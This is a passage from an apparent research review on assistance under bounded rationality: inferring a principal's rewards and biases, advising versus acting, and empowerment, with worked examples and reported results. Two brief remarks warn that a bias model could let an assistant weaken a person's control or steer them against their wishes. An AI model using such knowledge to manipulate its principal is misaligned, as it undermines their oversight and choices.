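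where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. In their gridworlds, with five actions and a top reward of 3, confusing 0.98 with 0.97 gives a limit of 500. The squared error there can't exceed 9, because the parameter lies between 1 and 4, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless c is above about 110. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound that ordinary errors do limited damage.

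*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights. If the assumed β is correct, the loss from using the inferred reward in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed standard, and more demonstrations don't remove it.

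According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a wrong model of behaviour still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

If an assistant chooses among a few plausible reward functions, it is reasonable to hope that a slightly wrong model of the person will lead to a slightly wrong goal. That hope is much less justified if the reward function it infers can take almost any form and it has to act in situations where it has never observed the person.

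### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Random slips can reveal how strong a preference is, as with tea and coffee, and systematic mistakes can be informative too. Suppose again that the kitchen is worth 1 now, and that the storeroom, two steps away, is worth either 3 or 5 on arrival. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 chooses the storeroom in both cases, so an assistant can't tell from the choice which value is right. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 values the storeroom at 0.75 or 1.25 now, so they choose the kitchen in the first case and the storeroom in the second. An assistant that knows their discount factor can tell the two cases apart after one choice.

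*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example with cars. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference.

In one study, researchers simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. The assistant knew exactly how the simulated person made decisions. After 30 steps, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. A moderate level of optimism revealed the most. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows only that irrationality can be informative.

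The advantage depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. In the two-room example, suppose the storeroom is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0.5. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 would choose the kitchen in either case, so the assistant should stay undecided after seeing that choice. If it assumes the person is far-sighted, it becomes confident that the storeroom is worth only 0.5, and when the true value is 3 it would have done better not to watch. An assistant that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise, which suggests that even a rough diagnosis is useful.

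### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

As in the block-building example, an assistant can be wrong about whether the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that must infer whether it may walk on the grass. People who don't mind the grass are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement when they are just walking, but always take the grass when they are teaching. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it assigns a probability of two thirds to the grass being off limits. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, which is false if the person doesn't mind the grass and just happened to take the pavement.

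Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one. Let U be the reward that the two players share. The literal person H₀ acts as if alone, and the literal robot R₀ responds as well as possible to that person. The teacher H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would, and the robot R₁ responds as well as possible to the teacher. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

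The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person, and the middle step holds because teaching improves the result when the robot is literal. A robot that reads a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that looks for lessons in ordinary behaviour. If the robot doesn't know which kind of person it has met, and both are common, reading literally is the safer choice.

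They then used data from 60 people who moved through grids of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing their route, and they often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show the learner which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, a robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with the first group than a literal robot did with the second.

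Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the robot that expected teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching came from cognitive science, and its settings were chosen to match these participants' behaviour. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differed in how much they taught, which hurts a robot that expects teaching more than it hurts a literal one. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference to the robot's accuracy.

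They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about their goals. Similarly, in the Minecraft experiments, the assistants trained with the models that best predicted people's moves were not the best assistants. Developers who choose a model of people by its predictions alone may therefore choose the wrong one.

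## Inferring how a principal errs, and helping despite it

Some people smoke every day but wish they could stop. An assistant that treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that they like smoking, because random mistakes wouldn't all point the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue that an assistant should infer a person's biases together with their preferences. Behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, so every method for inferring both needs an extra assumption.

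### Temptation on the way to lunch

Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. It divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes the $100. A month ahead, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110. An ordinary discount factor can't produce the reversal, because it shrinks value by the same proportion every day.

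In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An identical doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her route would be odd if she had wanted a doughnut from the beginning.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice when she gets it and −6 a step later, while the café is worth 8 on arrival and 8 a step later. In total the doughnut is worth 4 and the café 16. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps from home, the other is three steps away on the road to the café, and the café is five steps away. With a k of 1, she values her options like this:

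| Where Alice is | Nearest doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| at home | 10/3 − 6/4 ≈ 1.8 | 8/6 + 8/7 ≈ 2.5 |
| at the second shop's door | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7 | 8/3 + 8/4 ≈ 4.7 |

Suppose a woman sets out for a café but gives in to temptation at the door of a doughnut shop, and regrets it afterwards. If this happens on two days out of three, an assistant that assumes all her errors are random will infer that she prefers doughnuts, and may start ordering them for her.

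An assistant that allows for hyperbolic discounting can draw the opposite conclusion from a single walk. Suppose it knows k and the value of a doughnut, but not the value of the café, which Alice receives in two equal parts, on arrival and one step later. The café's total value must be above about 12, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and below 24, or she wouldn't have given in to the doughnut. So the café must be worth roughly three to six times as much to her as the doughnut.

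Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Their "sophisticated" agent, Beth, foresees hers and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. But if that route passes a noodle shop that is closed today, Beth may have taken it because she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed. Their program therefore infers preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and the type of agent together, starting with equal probabilities for every value within fixed ranges.

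The program then received data on three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took the long way to the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by asking people to judge the fictional diners' choices. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people first saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, and then gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. When 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's without that background, false beliefs and simple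 preferences fared better than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly.

The experiments suggest that people reason about bias much as the program does. They can't show that this reasoning leads to the right answer, because the diners had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement.

Their method avoids the impossibility result because it considers only a short list of planners, all of which pursue what the person wants, however clumsily. It also equates Alice's preference with the undiscounted total, so it treats what she wanted when she left home, rather than what she wanted at the shop door, as her true preference. Most people would probably agree in this case, but her behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

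With the right list, an assistant can also learn from a principal's mistakes, as with the short-sighted driver. In another example, from Chan and colleagues' *Human irrationality*, a person is near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person backs away whatever the rewards are, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning the planner from examples

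The list may also leave out the bias that matters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

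Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict the policy a person would follow, given a map and a reward function. To infer an unknown reward, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the observed policy.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the sign-flipped explanation, so they tried two further assumptions:

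- The assistant knows the true reward in some tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted its planner and its estimated rewards together to fit 8,000 policies with no known rewards.

The demonstrators were all simulated and moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. They were optimal, naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward. Across all 12 types, the average was 89.5 per cent with known rewards and 86.4 per cent with the assumption of near-optimality.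 With the same network, it was 79.7 per cent under the assumption that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0 per cent under the assumption that every demonstrator was optimal.

The results for the optimal demonstrator show again that good predictions aren't enough:

| Method | Reward earned (%) | Actions predicted in new grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9 | 62.0 |
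| learned planner, starting near optimal | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| exact planning calculation | 98.1 | 25.7 |

Without either assumption, the network predicted actions best but learned almost nothing useful about the reward. The exact calculation predicted actions poorly but revealed much more about the reward. Some of its errors are harmless, because a square often has several equally good moves and the calculation may pick a different one from the agent's.

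The last row also shows how much reward the network lost by only approximating a planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation beat both learned planners for every bias, even though it wrongly treated biased demonstrators as optimal. When the demonstrator was noisy but otherwise optimal, though, the exact calculation earned only 8.7 per cent, while both learned planners earned more than 91 per cent.

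*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training set contains many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a sample of situations labelled with their true reward. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method provably makes the best inference that the behaviour allows.

The researchers tested it on simulated robot arms, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled situations. In one test, the demonstrating arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress.

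The method also worked with arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. A consistent error does no harm because the network can learn to reverse it. Heavy random noise was more damaging. On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of the method did at least as well, for every type of demonstrator, as their planner with known rewards.

Collecting enough data could be hard. In a test where the arm circled a wrong position, cutting the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each reduced how much of the distance to the goal the robot closed, from 93 to 50 per cent for simple reaching and from 78 to 2 per cent for moving an object. When the labels didn't cover every situation the robot might get into, it sometimes learned a reward that it could exploit without reaching the goal.

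This method avoids the impossibility result because its training data already has reward labels and it assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as that data. In a simulation, researchers know the reward because they wrote it. With real people, they could assign goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β, but people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

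### Plans that run out halfway

Some mistakes happen because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. One player heads for a blue gem, finds that a second door needs another key, and turns back to fetch it. Another uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and gets stuck, because it should have collected two other keys first.

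A Boltzmann model handles the second player badly. Suppose the blue gem is worth 10, β is 1, and the player chooses between a step that keeps the gem within reach and one that loses it for good. The model gives the losing step a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An assistant that sees the player take that step will practically rule out the blue gem as the player's goal, even though it should help with this kind of mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even 18-month-old children offer help to adults whose plans have failed.

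In their model, the player searches for a plan until it has considered a certain number of situations, then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again from there. The model draws the search limit at random, usually from the middle of its range. The search itself is also imperfect. The probability that the player explores a situation s next is

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal g, and γ sets the amount of randomness. If one route looks 2 units cheaper than another, the player explores the worse one first 12 per cent of the time when γ is 1, and 38 per cent when γ is 4. If the search stops before it reaches the second door in three cases out of ten, the fatal step is quite likely for someone who wants the blue gem, so the assistant keeps that goal in mind.

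The assistant keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It gives more weight to guesses that match the player's moves and drops the poor ones. It extends a plan only when the player reaches its end or does something the plan doesn't cover. It can also bring back a discarded goal if the player gets close to it. Because it never has to work out a complete solution for every goal, the assistant often needed orders of magnitude less computation than a method based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and it was highly accurate on many kinds of puzzle.

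The model also assumes that the player's search aims at the goal and that the assistant knows roughly how the search works. It therefore excludes a player who searches carefully for a way to miss the gem.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models a planner that does a limited search, then makes a Boltzmann choice among actions based on the rough values from that search. The method also works without a fixed list of goals. In a game where players stack lettered blocks to spell words, it proposes words that fit the blocks already in place, such as "pink" when the i is on the n, and then tests each one with the planning model.

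### Forgetting what you saw

A person can also plan well but have bad information. Someone looking for a lost phone may check several odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who choose sensibly given what they remember but whose memories fade.

In a simulated maze, the player sees an object in a room at the bottom and has to walk to the matching object at the end of one of two corridors. At every step, each sighting in the player's memory disappears with a fixed probability, the forgetting rate. A player that never forgets looks once and goes straight to the correct corridor. At a rate of 0.4, the player stays to look several times, because one sighting has a 22 per cent chance of lasting three steps, while three sightings give a 52 per cent chance that at least one lasts that long. At a rate of 0.7,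 the player goes back to check, and at 1 it guesses a corridor without looking. An assistant that assumed perfect memory might take the repeated visits as a sign that the player liked the room.

Zhu and colleagues' program estimates the forgetting rate from the player's moves while also tracking what the player probably remembers. At first, it could not easily distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because both can lead to the same moves. After 100 steps, its average error was below 0.01.

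They then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the player of the object for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It rarely interrupted players with a forgetting rate of 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful players, usually just before they had to choose a corridor. When the rate was 0.9 or higher, it relied more on suggesting moves, since the player would probably forget a reminder immediately.

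This assistant avoids the impossibility result because it doesn't have to infer the goal. It already knows that the player wants the matching object, how the maze works and what form the forgetting takes. Without any of this knowledge, it would find it much harder to tell a poor memory from a change of mind.

### Inferring rationality from a contest

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, infer rewards and rationality together by watching two opponents play a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that each player chooses by the Boltzmann formula, given how the other actually plays. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. It is usual to describe the players' randomness by a temperature τ, which is 1/β. For any two actions a and b of one player,

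value of a − value of b = τ · log(P(a)/P(b))

The same ambiguity arises as with β, because multiplying every reward and τ by the same number leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the overall size of the reward parameters is known. They prove that the behaviour then determines both the rewards and the temperature, provided that the players don't choose completely at random and the equations contain enough independent information. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated rewards are still in the right proportions, but the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor as the size. For example, if the true size is 5 and the true temperature is 2, an analyst who assumes a size of 1 will estimate a temperature of 0.4. In simulated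 games, the proportions remained accurate even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten.

Fixing the size of the rewards leaves their sign undetermined, so the method also requires a positive temperature. This rules out the case where both players are trying to lose.

### When the principal has the last word

An assistant that knows the principal's goal and bias can still fail if it only recommends the best action, because the principal can refuse. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, imagine a person who asks a self-driving car to take them to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where this person will take the wheel and stop, so the car does better to take a detour.

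In the model, the car proposes each action and the person either accepts it or makes some effort to override it. The person overrides an action if it looks worse than their preferred action by more than the effort of overriding. At the shop door, Alice's earlier numbers make stopping for a doughnut look 2.3 better than driving on. At home, a detour that adds two steps looks only 0.6 worse than the direct route. If she counts the effort of overriding the car as between 0.6 and 2.3, she will interrupt the direct journey but accept the detour. In simulations with time-inconsistent people and people who misjudged probabilities, the assistant could steer them towards better decisions when overriding it took enough effort.

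The detour is consistent with what Alice asked for before she set out. But the same method would let a car steer people away from something they wanted if it had inferred their goals incorrectly.

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that good suggestions can leave a person worse off than no help. Their example can be retold as a walk where a safe path leads to a view worth 0.5 and a ridge path leads to a fork. One branch of the fork reaches a summit worth 1, and the other ends in an accident worth −1. Without help, a walker takes the safe path, and would choose a branch at random if they reached the fork.

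The best possible walk follows the ridge to the summit, so an assistant that suggests the best action at each point recommends the ridge and then the summit. The walker accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. The expected result is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

| Chance of accepting each suggestion | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
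| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A walker who accepts the first suggestion and ignores the second may end up on the wrong branch. The advice therefore helps only if α is above one half. Below that, the assistant should recommend the safe path.

In Dieckow and Murena's model, the assistant treats each suggestion as an action that has its intended effect with probability α and otherwise leads to whatever the walker would have done without it. They prove that an assistant that knows α and the walker's habits can always find suggestions that do at least as well as no help. An assistant that doesn't know α or the walker's habits can learn them from the walker's responses, but it has to distinguish following a suggestion from doing the same thing by coincidence. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the walker does what the assistant suggested. If there was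 a 10 per cent chance that they would have done this anyway, the probability that α is 0.8 rises to 0.75. If the chance was 90 per cent, it rises only to 0.52.

The experiments used simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid and were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. Over 20 random sets of these attractions, advice that took the user's habits into account led to better and more consistent results than advice to take the best actions for the task, especially when users rarely accepted suggestions. At acceptance rates up to 0.3, an assistant that had to learn about the user did as well as one that already had this information. Greatly overestimating α did the most damage. When users became less willing to listen over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments.

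In the assistant's model, the goal was to reach the target, so the assistant treated the landmarks as distractions. But if someone avoids a street because they were once attacked there, avoiding it may be a bias or part of what they want. The model can't distinguish between the two, because its designers decided in advance what would count as a bias.

### Advice when the goal is unknown too

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski study an assistant that starts out knowing neither a person's goal nor their biases. It makes suggestions by asking "have you considered doing this?", and the person decides whether to follow them. In their model, the person first picks an action by the Boltzmann formula, then uses the formula again, with a separate parameter β₂, to decide whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion. This decision depends on how much better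 the suggestion looks to the person, who may misunderstand the problem. With a β₂ of 2, a person accepts a suggestion 88 per cent of the time if it looks 1 unit better than their own choice, but only 12 per cent of the time if a bias makes the same suggestion look 1 unit worse. The assistant learns from refusals as well as actions, and it plans ahead for what its future advice might reveal.

In one set of simulations, a simulated person planned a day trip of up to 12 hours, choosing from 100 places based on their topics of interest and admission prices. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that recognises this bias could suggest a few stops towards a distant museum, until the route passes close enough for the person to consider the museum.

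Over 75 trips, once people had made at least 18 choices, those who were advised had significantly better plans than those helped by any of the alternatives, which included assistants that inferred the person's preferences and then finished the plan themselves. An assistant that could both give advice and change the plan directly was ahead after 8 choices. After 11 choices, the advising assistant also did better than versions that assumed everyone or nobody had the anchoring bias.

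In the second task, the simulated person decided how much of each of three products to make every day and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs of 50 days, with later rewards discounted.

| Kind of help | Average reward |
|---|---|
| none | 123.7 |
| assistant acts and sometimes hands back control | 163.1 |
| assistant watches, infers the reward, then takes over | 165.6 |
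| advice and direct action | 175.0 |
| advice only | 185.5 |
| assistant acts with the true reward | 187.6 |

De Peuter and Kaski found that the advising assistant inferred the reward only slightly more accurately than the others. They think most of its advantage came from people rejecting bad advice, which limits the damage when the assistant is wrong. This requires the person to recognise bad advice. Advice also takes effort to consider. For someone who wanted to make very few decisions about production, it was better to let the assistant take over from the start, using only its prior beliefs.

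These results probably overstate how well the assistant would do with real people. The simulated people followed the same general model that the assistant used to interpret them, so it only had to infer their particular preferences and biases. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that model is wrong. They also warn that an accurate model of someone's biases could help an assistant find ways to weaken that person's control.

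### Helping people find out what they like

All these methods assume that the principal already has a goal, even if they pursue it badly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is about a person who has to try things to find out what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. In each round of the assistive version, the person asks for an option, the robot chooses that option or a different one, and the person receives the reward. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards.

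If the person already knows what they like and only makes random slips, the robot can give them whatever they have asked for most often. The total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Suppose there are two dishes, one worth 1 more than the other, and the person asks for the better one 60 per cent of the time. The expected total loss is then below about 50, even over thousands of meals.

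The same rule can fail when the person is learning. Suppose someone has a familiar dish that pleases them half the time and a new one that would please them 80 per cent of the time. They always order the dish with the best record so far. If the new dish disappoints them the first time, a one-in-five chance, they never order it again. A robot that treats this as a settled preference will keep serving the familiar dish, which will please the person at 50 per cent of meals on average instead of 80 per cent. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can happen with any robot that uses the most-requested rule for a learner who never experiments.

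A robot that knows the person is learning can occasionally serve the new dish anyway. If it keeps trying every option, but less and less often, the person learns accurately how good each one is. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss then falls to zero, provided that the person asks most often for whatever has been best so far. This assumption lets the robot infer preferences from requests. The person can be a poor learner as long as their requests honestly reflect their experience.

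Some poor learners are especially easy to help. Suppose a person asks a robot for the same dish again if they enjoyed it and for a different one if they didn't. If one dish pleases them 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, then choosing alone they would eat the worse dish at about 29 per cent of meals, however long they continued. But the robot can infer from each request whether they enjoyed the last meal, so it can learn as quickly as if it saw the rewards itself, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner. In general, a person who chooses well alone may be harder to help than one who chooses badly but reveals more about what they enjoy.

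In a study with no human participants, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated learners. The robots tended to make the learner try the options first, then watch what the learner asked for, and finally settle on the apparent favourite. When the researchers trained a robot on the assumption that the learner already knew their preferences, it skipped the first stage.

The project began with a more general model of people who learn their own preferences, and Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, now thinks that narrowing it to bandits removed much of what made it interesting. In Chan's view, almost nobody in AI safety has built on the paper, mainly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and led to few useful ideas. By 2022, developers usually trained a reward model on people's judgements instead, without representing people's uncertainty about their own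 preferences. *AssistanceZero* has since weakened the objection that assistance games are too hard to apply to large models, but only for principals who already know what they want.

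## Helping without inferring the goal

Every assistant described so far estimates what the principal wants or would choose, then acts on the estimate. The estimate can be badly wrong if the assistant misunderstands how the principal makes decisions. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to help without estimating a reward function. In adaptive play, the assistant searches for the best joint behaviour by watching how the principal responds to its actions. In empowerment, the assistant gives the principal more control over what happens next, whatever the principal's goal is.

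### Adaptive play

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that helps its wearer walk. People adjust their walk to save energy, but the exoskeleton can only measure how they move, not how much effort it takes. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, study a simplified version of this problem. A person chooses a number h and a machine chooses a number m. Both try to minimise a cost that only the person knows. In the experiments the cost was

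c(h, m) = ½h² + ½m²

which is lowest when h and m are both 0. The machine starts with guesses of the best values, ĥ and m̂.

It could simply try different values of m and watch the person. But with this cost, the person's best reply is h = 0 whatever m is, so the replies would reveal nothing about which m is better. Isa and colleagues therefore make m depend on h:

m = L(h − ĥ) + m̂

If the slope L is 0, m stays at m̂. If L is 1, m moves with h, so the person can steer it towards the values they prefer.

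Suppose ĥ is 0.4 and m̂ is 0.6. In each round, the machine tries two rules:

- With the constant rule, m = 0.6. The person can change only their own number and picks h = 0.
- With the sloped rule, m = h + 0.2. The cost is now ½h² + ½(h + 0.2)², which is lowest at h = −0.1, where m = 0.1.

The machine takes its new ĥ from the first reply and its new m̂ from the second, so the guesses become 0 and 0.1. In the next round the sloped rule is m = h + 0.1, the person picks h = −0.05, and m̂ falls to 0.05. After that, m̂ halves every round and is about 0.0002 after ten rounds. The machine has found the lowest point without learning the cost anywhere else.

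Isa and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online, who moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size showed the cost. Participants played ten rounds, with ten seconds for each rule. Eighty people played this version, with eight different pairs of starting guesses. The machine's guesses quickly approached the best values, much as in simulations. The method also worked in three larger games with 20 people each, where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. These games took longer because the machine has to test each slope separately. With two numbers on each side it needs five trials per round, and with ten on each side it would need 101.

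Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, prove that a more general version converges. The helper's rule always passes through the previous pair of actions, so the other agent can keep the cost unchanged by repeating its last action. If it does anything else, and is minimising the cost, the cost falls. According to Isa's poster on the work, the proof needs three conditions:

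- The cost function is smooth.
- The cost function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that it gets steeper the further the cost is above its minimum. There are then no flat places or false minima where the search could stop.
- The rules are suitably aligned with the problem, which presumably means that they have to offer directions in which the cost falls.

The expected excess cost after k rounds is then at most ρᵏ times the initial excess, for some ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.8, ten rounds remove about 89 per cent of the excess. Noise in the other agent's replies adds a term to the bound that more rounds don't remove, and steeper rules amplify this noise. The method also worked when the other agent was a reinforcement learning program and the two had to balance a pole on a cart.

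Adaptive play doesn't estimate a goal, but it still assumes that the person responds to each rule by at least approximately minimising their true cost. In the scalar game, if someone always stops 0.05 too far to the right, both of the machine's guesses settle at 0.05, however many rounds they play. Similarly, if a wearer limps out of habit after an injury has healed, the exoskeleton would learn to support the limp. The experiments can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose the cost, displayed it on the screen, and excluded people who failed to get close to the minimum in five attempts at an attention check.

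### Empowerment as a measure of control

A helper can also open both doors for the person with the box and let them decide where to go. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turn this idea into an objective for an assistant, using a measure called empowerment that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed in 2005. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(a₁…a_T ; s_T | s)

Here a₁…a_T is a sequence of T actions by the person, and s_T is the resulting state. I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions provide about that state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

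| The hall | What the person can choose | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| both doors shut | only the hall | 0 bits |
| kitchen door open | hall or kitchen | 1 bit |
| both doors open | hall, kitchen or storeroom | 1.58 bits |
| a moving floor carries them to a random room | nothing | 0 bits |

The last row shows that empowerment measures the person's control over the outcome, not the number of possible outcomes. The person could end up in either room, but nothing they do affects which. Opening a door also doesn't always increase empowerment. In Du and colleagues' example, a robot controls four doors, one of which is too small for the person and two of which lead to the same place. Opening the small door adds no empowerment, and neither does opening the second door to the same place.

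Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulation where a person on a grid had to reach a target but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the target. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre with blocks on all four sides.

| Assistant | Target reached (%) | Average steps when successful |
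|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100 | 2.6 |
| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55 | 3.3 |
| infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50 | 2.3 |
| maximises empowerment | 100 | 4.8 |

Goal inference was best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes moved a block onto the target. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant did not infer a goal, so it could not infer the wrong one, but it took nearly twice as many steps as the best goal-inferring assistant.

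They also trained copilot programs for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game, and tested them with 20 people. The copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also earned a bonus for empowerment. The second copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

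True empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the bonus instead measured how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random futures. This substitute can be high because of randomness rather than control, so it would give the hall with the moving floor a high score.

### Larger problems and language models

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that Du and colleagues' method did worse than random help on grids with more blocks. They replaced the most control a person could have with the control they actually exert, which they call effective empowerment:

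E(π_H, π_R) = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t) ]

π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the assistant, a_t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. To estimate this, the program learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has.

Suppose both doors are open and someone goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten and to the storeroom otherwise. Their choice of room carries 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if they chose each room equally often. If they always go to the kitchen, it carries none. Taken literally, the measure therefore gives an assistant no reason to open the kitchen door for someone who only ever wants to go there. An assistant that learns from people with varied goals should have this problem less often.

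Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant scored 91 points with the new method, compared with 69 with a random assistant, 39 with one that inferred a reward and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The last two did worse than random, so they were weak baselines in that kitchen. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens.

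They also prove a link between empowerment and reward. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, then

average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment)

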